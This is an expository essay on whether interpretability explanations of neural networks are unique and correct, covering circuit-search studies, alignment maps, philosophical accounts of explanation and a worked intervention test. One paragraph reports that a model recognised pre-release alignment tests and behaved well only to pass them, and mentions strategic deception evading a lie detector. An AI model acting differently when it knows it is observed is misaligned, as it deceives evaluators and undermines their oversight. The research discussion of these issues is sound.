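| The neurons that carry out an algorithm | Interchange accuracy of 100% | 159 placements for the two algorithms together |

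The first search alone gave 45,543 combinations of circuit and interpretation. There are so many partly because a neuron's activation is continuous, while the inputs and outputs of a logical operation can only be 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If we count activations above 0.3 as 1, the neuron computes OR, but if we count only those above 0.7, it computes AND. Each choice must also fit the labels of later neurons, but many combinations meet this requirement.

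Some of these differences are slight. In another XOR network, 4 of 56 candidate algorithms passed. One combines "A or B" with "not both", and another combines "neither" with "both". "Neither" is the opposite of "A or B", and "both" is the opposite of "not both", so these two algorithms describe the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 exchanged. A more substantial difference is that, for the first algorithm, either of two neurons could be the one that computes "A or B". The totals are therefore a poor measure of how many substantially different explanations there are, but there is clearly more than one.

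The number of explanations that passed grew quickly with the size of the network. Increasing each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. The larger figures are underestimates, because Méloux and colleagues skipped the biggest circuits to keep the search manageable. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

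Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four operations. This may be because a network that does more has less spare capacity. Adding noise to the training inputs nearly halved the average number of circuits, from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

These networks are tiny, and the problem could be milder in models trained on more varied tasks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The search covered only the selected groups, so it may have missed other explanations, even for confident answers.

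### Maps that can align any algorithm with any network

Algorithm-first searches in language models usually look for directions in a layer's activations, not individual neurons. They use a reversible function, or alignment map, to re-express the activations so that one part stands for a variable in the algorithm. Distributed alignment search uses a linear map, which amounts to rotating the axes. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without it the test becomes empty. For any algorithm and any network, some map gives perfect interchange accuracy, provided that:

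- the possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can;
- every layer gives different inputs different activations;
- every layer has, for each possible output, some activation that produces it;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network performs the task correctly.

The adding network shows how a map can do this. Suppose someone claims that the network first computes x − y and then adds 2y + z, which gives the right total. Copying x − y from the input (4, 1, 6), where it is 3, into a run on (1, 2, 3) should then give 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. Each input produces a different activation, so a flexible enough map can identify the input from its activation, compute x − y and attach it as a label. After the swap, the map can return any activation that makes the network output 10. The claim therefore passes even if only the map computes x − y.

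Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable, though the third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies. The theorem establishes only that such a map exists, so they also tried to learn one from data. On a yes/no task about whether pairs of inputs match, a non-linear map reached over 80% interchange accuracy in a network with random weights. When they used linear maps on the trained network, the relevant variables seemed much harder to find in the third layer, but this difference between layers disappeared with non-linear maps. One of the three algorithms they tried stayed near 50% with every kind of map, possibly because the maps were still too small.

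They repeated the experiment on the names task, using Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's single variable records which of the two people gives something to the other. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy even in models with random weights, which can't do the task, so the map must have supplied the computation the model lacked. In the largest model, a linear map came close to 100% only after full training, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress on the task.

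If the map is restricted to linear functions, alignment is no longer guaranteed, so passing the test again provides some evidence for an explanation. But the restriction assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks don't. They found no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. Even linear maps sometimes gave a higher interchange accuracy than the model's accuracy on the task, so they may also have learned part of the task.

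Testing on new material is another safeguard. Accuracy on the names task was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data. In the BlackboxNLP shared task, non-linear components substantially improved the search for variables, but some of that improvement could come from the map itself. Running the same search on a randomised copy of the model would help measure how much.

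A linear map doesn't make an explanation unique either. Méloux and colleagues found their many explanations by assigning meanings directly to neurons, without any learned map.

### Two studies of circuits in language models

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether the different circuits that searches return in language models are interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that they were after varying the prompts, but Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis and concluded that they were not. Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would give compatible accounts of the same system when writing the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk uses.

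| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models, 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters | GPT-2 small |
| Task | Copy the token that followed a sequence when it first appeared | The names task |
| What varied | How common the prompt's tokens are, and the sample of prompts | Search objective, ablation, grading metric, size threshold and other settings |
| Circuits | 75 | 3,218 distinct circuits from 7,561 analyses |
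| Connections that two circuits share | 37–76% on average for prompts of different token frequency, depending on the model | 4% for the median pair |
| Examples that both circuits get right or both get wrong | 78–93%, leaving out the smallest model | 60% |

Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for connections under five conditions: four ranges of token frequency and a mixed control. They started with the connections found under all five, then added those found only for one range. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on prompts from that range and by 0.733 on the others, so connections that looked specialised for rare words helped almost as much with common ones. Across the five models, the gain on other conditions was 81–97% of the gain on the condition where the added connections were found.

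To check that their method could detect a real difference, they also trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This check is useful, but the two rules solve different problems. Two separate mechanisms that could each copy any token would both work on every range of frequencies, so the transfer test wouldn't tell them apart. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all the circuits' accuracy in every model but the smallest, which is better evidence for a common mechanism. The connections common to all five conditions also included most of the attention heads known to copy tokens.

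Mahale used fixed code to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers mainly produced the behaviour and how widely it was spread. Pairs of analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. In the most common statement, from 41.1% of analyses, the early layers mainly produced the behaviour. In the next most common, from 28.5%, the late layers did. Requiring the same grading metric lowered the disagreement only to 59.4%.

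Circuit size explains much of the rest, since the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed for 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. That average includes circuits with 5,000 or more connections, which always gave the same statement. Random circuits that large did too, because they included every component. For smaller circuits, the statements differed for 34% to 58% of pairs, depending on size.

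To test whether his circuits were interchangeable, Mahale used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two circuits each answer 90% of examples correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of examples, and kappa is 0. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, so knowing which examples one circuit got right barely helped predict which ones another got right.

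This is weaker evidence of a conflict than it appears, because the agreement figures from Bayat Makou and colleagues might give a similar kappa. Their circuits for the four larger models were right on about 88–96% of examples. If the circuits made unrelated mistakes, they would agree on about 79–92%, almost exactly the 78–93% reported. The case for interchangeability therefore rests on the transfer results and the shared connections.

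Many of Mahale's circuits also barely perform the task. Average accuracy was 0.51 at the low end of the size range, about the same as guessing between two names, and 0.95 at the high end. A third of the analyses produced circuits with only 10 connections. More than half of the surviving analyses used comprehensiveness, which gives a circuit a higher score if removing it damages the output. A few connections can score well on this measure because they are necessary for an answer, even if they aren't enough to produce it. Bayat Makou and colleagues instead chose settings that kept their circuits accurate. For the four larger models, every circuit had at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

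The studies therefore mostly measure different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that when only the prompts change, one search method returns different circuits that do the same job. Mahale found that different methods, including ones with different standards for a good circuit, lead analysts to different statements. Both findings can be true, and both mean that a single discovered circuit shouldn't be presented as the mechanism. Checking whether the results conflict would require running the transfer test on Mahale's circuits, keeping only those that perform the task well, and calculating kappa for both sets of circuits.

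### What to report

One response is to report every explanation that passes. For the network with two copies of X, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting that either pathway is enough when the tests can't separate them. Mahale proposes listing all the defensible analyses and publishing the share that support the most common statement. His loosest standard requires 80%, but the names task reached only 41%. Reporting this share is more honest than publishing one favourable analysis, but the share depends on who writes the list. Adding ten minor variants of one method would raise the share for the statement that method tends to produce. If hundreds of thousands of explanations pass, someone also has to summarise the list before it can explain anything.

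Researchers could instead claim only what the explanations have in common. If every passing explanation of the clinic chatbot's dose starts from the leaflet, the pharmacist can act on that without knowing which attention heads are involved. But a strict version of this rule discards redundant causes. The A-only and B-only circuits have no internal node in common, so researchers would have nothing to report. In the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, the connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Keeping the connections that appear in most of the circuits worked much better there, but the result depends on which circuits the search finds. If four of five searches returned A, a majority rule would leave out B.

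Adding requirements can also reduce the number of explanations. Simplicity can't decide between A-only and B-only, which are equally simple, and Méloux and colleagues found that it didn't single out one explanation in their networks. They also ask why one extra node should be enough to reject an entirely different explanation. Training doesn't guarantee that a network uses the simplest mechanism, so preferring the simplest explanation might select a false one. Adding more interventions is better, because they test what the network does and can only shrink the set of passing explanations. But a network with 100 components has more than 10³⁰ possible combinations to disable, so researchers can try only a tiny fraction of them.

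The remaining response is to accept several explanations as correct at different levels. "The network adds three numbers" and "the network adds x and y, then z" can both be true. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that interpretations depend on the chosen level of abstraction and therefore can't be unique. At the most detailed level, a circuit is an interpretation of itself. But this response resolves only disagreements between levels, and Méloux and colleagues kept the level fixed when they counted explanations. It also doesn't reconcile the claim that the early layers dominate with the claim that the late layers do.

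One could accept conflicting explanations as equally useful, but only if they make the same predictions about every intervention that matters to the user. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics in this way, since they describe different quantities but make identical predictions. A-only and B-only make the same predictions for every ordinary input, but if a developer believed A-only and disabled A to stop an unwanted behaviour, the behaviour would continue.

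## What it takes to call an explanation correct

An explanation can pass a test and still be wrong about the model, so researchers have to decide what makes an explanation correct. Philosophers of science and AI researchers offer at least four standards: the explanation matches the model's computation, correctly predicts the effects of interventions, predicts the model's behaviour, or serves a stated purpose. An explanation can meet one standard and fail another.

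### Four accounts of correctness

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that a network's internal computation is already an implicit explanation of its outputs, which researchers should try to extract. On this view, an explanation is correct to the extent that the values it gives for each layer match the model's activations over a stated range of inputs. For example, if a network adds x, y and z, and a certain layer holds x + y according to an explanation, that layer should hold 3 for the input (1, 2, 3). Producing the same outputs is not enough if the algorithms differ. This standard requires the network to have a single computation to compare the explanation with. The paper argues that it does. In practice, though, that computation would be hard to identify, because many different explanations of even tiny networks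 pass the same tests.

The philosopher James Woodward holds in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) that something is an explanation if and only if it answers a range of questions about what would happen if things were different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* lists the conditions from his 2003 book, *Making Things Happen*. An explanation needs a true causal generalisation E = f(C), actual values of C from which the outcome E follows, and correct answers about how E would change if someone intervened on C.

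The generalisation doesn't have to be a law of nature. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of a plant whose height depends on water and fertilizer:

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertilizer + unknown influences

If a₁ is 2 centimetres per litre, 3 more litres of water should add about 6 centimetres to the plant's height. The formula explains the height if this roughly happens, even though it would fail for a flooded plant.

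Woodward also requires an intervention to affect the outcome only through the supposed cause and to be uncorrelated with the outcome's other causes. A falling barometer reading precedes a storm, but turning the dial by hand doesn't cause one, so the reading doesn't explain the storm. Deleting a sentence from a prompt violates the first requirement if the deletion also changes whom "he" refers to in the next sentence.

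The predictive standard ignores how the explanation is related to the model's workings. Yang and colleagues list generalizability among the properties of a good explanation, and note that researchers measure it for a surrogate model by scoring its predictions on test data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, express a similar idea as two probabilities:

accuracy = P(data used to form the explanation | explanation)

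fruitfulness = P(new data | explanation)

If one explanation gives each of ten new, independent outputs a probability of 0.9 and another gives each 0.5, multiplying the probabilities gives fruitfulness scores of about 0.35 and 0.001. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat these scores as evidence that an explanation is true, whereas a strictly predictive account would define correctness by the scores alone.

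Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Neel Nanda and colleagues, judges interpretability research by its results on concrete tasks. One of its examples comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model was recognising the tests and behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted an internal direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Their understanding of what was happening inside the model was very incomplete but sufficient for this purpose.

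The post advises on which research to do, and it doesn't define a correct explanation as a useful one. It also warns that success on a task can mislead. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would do well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

### Three cases that divide the accounts

Suppose a model can add any two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and one researcher explains it with a table of all 10,000 sums. A second model gives the same outputs by recalling stored sums, but another researcher says that it adds digit by digit and carries. A third model, used in hiring, recommends a candidate and gives a true reason for the recommendation but omits a more important one.

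| Account | Table of every sum | "It adds and carries", for a model that recalls | True reason that omits a stronger one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the computation | Wrong if the model calculates | Wrong | Partly right |
| Answers questions about interventions | Right for inputs, silent on internal states | Right for inputs, wrong for internal states | Right about the stated reason, silent on the other |
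| Predicts behaviour | Right | Right | Depends on which cases the test includes |
| Serves a purpose | Good for checking answers, poor for repairs | Good for checking answers, poor for repairs | Some use to the candidate, misleading for an auditor |

The table of sums predicts perfectly and answers every question about changed inputs, so it satisfies two of the accounts. Most people would still prefer the explanation that the model adds the numbers. Franklin-Hall's *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* (2016) raises a related objection to Woodward's account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, the account would always rate a more detailed explanation above a simpler one, because the more detailed one always answers more what-if questions. Woodward has since replied. For a language model, a complete table is also impossible to write, because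 a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens.

Matching the computation rules out the table if the model calculates, but it lets in something just as unhelpful, a record of every operation in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that such a record is a valid explanation. It concerns the network itself and not the sampling procedure, refers to things that really exist in it, traces causes step by step, and makes predictions that could turn out false. They deny that it is a good explanation, because it compresses nothing. (The restriction to the network also means that a valid explanation of this kind can't say why a chatbot picked one of two equally likely words.)

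They therefore propose a list of explanatory virtues for choosing between valid explanations. These include precision, consistency, accounting for many observations together, and appealing to general laws. They rank simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary highest. An explanation is hard to vary if small edits can't improve

hv(E) = log accuracy(E) − k(E)

where k is a measure of complexity. This penalises someone who rescues a failing explanation by adding exceptions.

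The choice of k strongly affects hv. If k is the length of the explanation as written, the table needs about 80,000 bits, at 8 bits per sum, while a rule for adding might need a few hundred. Both predict perfectly, so the rule has a much higher hv. But k could also be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. A short program that adds can print the whole table, so the table would be almost as simple as the rule. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include both measures and say that how to define simplicity for interpretability is an open question.

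Prediction fails more seriously on the pair of models with identical outputs, because no test of their outputs can separate them. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) demonstrates this with two small networks, one that feeds its activity back into itself and one that passes it in a single direction. Both have exactly the same relationship between input and output at the moment when the experimenter reads the output. Recording one internal unit, however, gave odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units gave the same odds in about four trials. But when several units remained hidden, even unlimited recordings could leave part of the mechanism undetermined.

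Internal interventions can distinguish the calculating model from the recalling one. Suppressing the carry in the calculating model should change its answer to every sum that carries, whereas changing one stored sum in the recalling model should change only that answer. Woodward's conditions leave open whether an explanation must get internal interventions right, so whoever makes the claim has to specify this. The distinction between calculating and recalling also depends on the level of description, since a model that adds digit by digit may still have to recall that 7 + 5 is 12.

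Suppose the hiring model recommends a candidate in 80% of runs and gives her experience as the reason. The rate drops to 70% if she has less experience, and to 30% if she is replaced by a man with the same experience. The stated reason is true because experience does make a difference, and Woodward's conditions don't require an explanation to name the largest cause. His 1997 paper also covers only general patterns, partly to avoid single events with more than one sufficient cause. That excludes a common situation in generated text, where two parts of a prompt can each be enough to produce an output.

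A prediction test would score the hiring explanation well if the test candidates differed only in experience, and badly if they also differed in sex. Philosophers who explain things by their mechanisms also disagree about omissions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carl Craver regards a description that leaves out relevant detail as only a "mechanism sketch", while his critics think leaving out detail can improve an explanation.

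An explanation's usefulness depends on the reader. Subhash and colleagues point out that someone who will act on a list of factors needs every item on it to work, while a scientist looking for new ideas may accept some false items to miss fewer real ones. The candidate can act on the advice to gain experience, but the same explanation would badly mislead an auditor looking for discrimination. It would be odd to call the explanation correct for the candidate and incorrect for the auditor, because both are asking about the same model. It is better to use the reader's purpose to decide which questions an explanation has to answer.

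The intervention account fits most claims that an output has some feature because of part of the input. Under this account, a short explanation can be correct if its claims about the effects of changes are true, and an omission becomes apparent as soon as someone asks about the missing factor. Claims about the model's algorithm also need evidence from inside the model.

### Defining correctness before choosing a method

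Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, want researchers to make this choice before they design an explanation method. They complain that many methods work the other way round. The paper that introduced LIME, for instance, doesn't define which features would be the correct ones to highlight, so the method's own output becomes the definition of importance. They propose this order instead:

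1. Find out what users need to know.
2. State it as a formal problem, with requirements for a correct answer.
3. Design a method to solve that problem.
4. Analyse in theory whether the method meets the requirements.
5. Test it on data where the correct explanation is known.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

One of their examples shows how two reasonable definitions can conflict. A model predicts Y from two measurements, X₁ and X₂, where X₂ is unrelated to Y and X₁ = Y − X₂. The best linear model adds the measurements, which cancels X₂ and leaves Y. Suppose Y is 5 and X₂ is 2, so X₁ is 3 and the model outputs 5. If a researcher sets the X₂ input to 0 and leaves X₁ alone, the output falls to 3, so X₂ would count as important under a removal test. But if X₂ had actually been 0 when measured, X₁ would have been 5 and the output would still be 5, so by that comparison X₂ makes no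 difference.

Haufe and colleagues say a method fails if it gives X₂ any importance, because X₂ contains no information about Y. They are right if the user wants to learn about Y, for example to find the causes of a disease. But a faithful explanation of the model should mention X₂, because the model adds it to get the answer. Haufe and colleagues accept that different uses need different definitions of correctness. They also accept that nobody can formally prove that a definition captures what users meant, so researchers have to check it with users.

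### Testing one claim step by step

The following procedure applies the intervention account to a claim about generated text:

1. State the contrast.
2. Fix the target quantity.
3. Choose the intervention and what randomness to hold fixed.
4. Name rival explanations that predict something else.
5. Run a control that should fail and one that should pass.
6. Test the claim on new inputs.
7. State the range over which the test applies.

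Suppose a model summarises a six-paragraph article about a company fined for polluting a river. The claim is that the summary mentions the fine because the second paragraph reports it. All the results below are invented.

A claim that uses "because" needs an alternative to the outcome and an alternative to the cause. If the claim is that a summary mentions a fine because the article's second paragraph reports one, the alternatives are a summary that doesn't mention a fine and an article that doesn't report one. The claim doesn't cover whether the report had to be in the second paragraph, or why the summary gives a particular amount. Reading the texts can already refute the claim, if the second paragraph says only that prosecutors were seeking a fine or if the summary mentions the cost of cleaning the river but no penalty.

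The researcher measures the probability that a summary mentions a fine imposed on the company, in any wording. She writes down what counts as a mention and checks the automatic scorer against 100 summaries she labelled herself. She decides in advance that the report must raise the probability by at least 0.30 for her to accept the claim. Of 200 summaries of the original article, 164 mention the fine, a rate of 0.82. A rate below 0.30 would have refuted the claim immediately, because removing the report couldn't then lower the rate by 0.30.

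For the intervention, she replaces the sentence about the fine with one of similar length about the hearing date. Deleting the whole paragraph would also remove the court's name and might disrupt the next paragraph. She keeps the model version, instructions and sampling settings the same, but draws fresh random numbers for every summary, because she is comparing rates. Only 18 of 200 new summaries mention a fine, so the rate falls by 0.73, from 0.82 to 0.09. If the rate had fallen only to 0.78, her rule would have counted the claim as refuted.

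As with the patient's wrong dose, the two rates give only a range for the chance that the report was necessary for the original summary. That chance is at least 1 − 0.09/0.82, or 89%.

Other explanations might also account for the mention, so she looks for changes on which they disagree with the claim:

| Rival explanation | Change to the article | Prediction if the rival is right | Invented result |
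|---|---|---|---|
| The model adds a fine to any story about pollution | Replace the report | The rate stays near 0.82 | 0.09 |
| The model remembers the case from its training | Raise the fine from €2 million to €3 million | Summaries still say €2 million | 157 of 160 mentions say €3 million |
| The model covers whatever is in the second paragraph | Move the report to the fifth paragraph | The rate falls to about 0.09 | 0.61 |

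If the first two predictions had come true, they would have refuted the claim. The result for the last rival is less clear. Moving the report lowers the rate by 0.21, so its position matters, but the model usually mentions the fine wherever the report is. The claim is therefore true but incomplete, like the hiring model's stated reason. A fall to 0.09 would have refuted any version of the claim in which the report alone is enough.

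For the control that should fail, the researcher replaces an unrelated sentence, about the year the company was founded, with another of the same length. The rate is 0.80, close to the original 0.82. If it had dropped to about 0.09, any edit would have had the same effect, which would refute the claim that the report in particular mattered. For the control that should pass, she adds an instruction to end the summary with an invented reporter's name. The name appears in 97% of summaries with the instruction and in none without it, so the test can detect a cause she knows is there. If the test had missed this cause, she would have had to repair it before drawing any conclusion, including a negative one.

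The results so far apply to one article, so she tests whether the claim holds more generally on 40 new articles with a fine in the second paragraph. She generates 50 summaries of each, with and without the report. She predicts beforehand that the rate will fall by at least 0.30 in 30 or more articles, and it does in 33. Fewer than 30 would have refuted the general claim but not the claim about the river article. Five of the seven exceptions report the fine again later, so the model still has a source after she replaces the first report. Excluding those five afterwards would overstate how well her prediction did. She therefore tests the narrower claim on 20 fresh articles that report a fine only once, and the rate falls by at least 0.30 in 19.

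The claim itself should state the conditions under which it holds. Woodward's generalisations hold only under some interventions, just as the formula for a spring's force stops working when the spring is stretched too far. The researcher can say that, for this model version and these settings, reporting a fine once in a short English news article usually makes the summary at least 30 percentage points more likely to mention it. She should add that the effect is smaller when the fine appears later in the river article, and that she has not tested how the network passes the information to the summary. Finding no such rise in most new articles of the same kind would refute the claim, but finding none in a 40-page court judgment would not, because the claim covers only short news articles.
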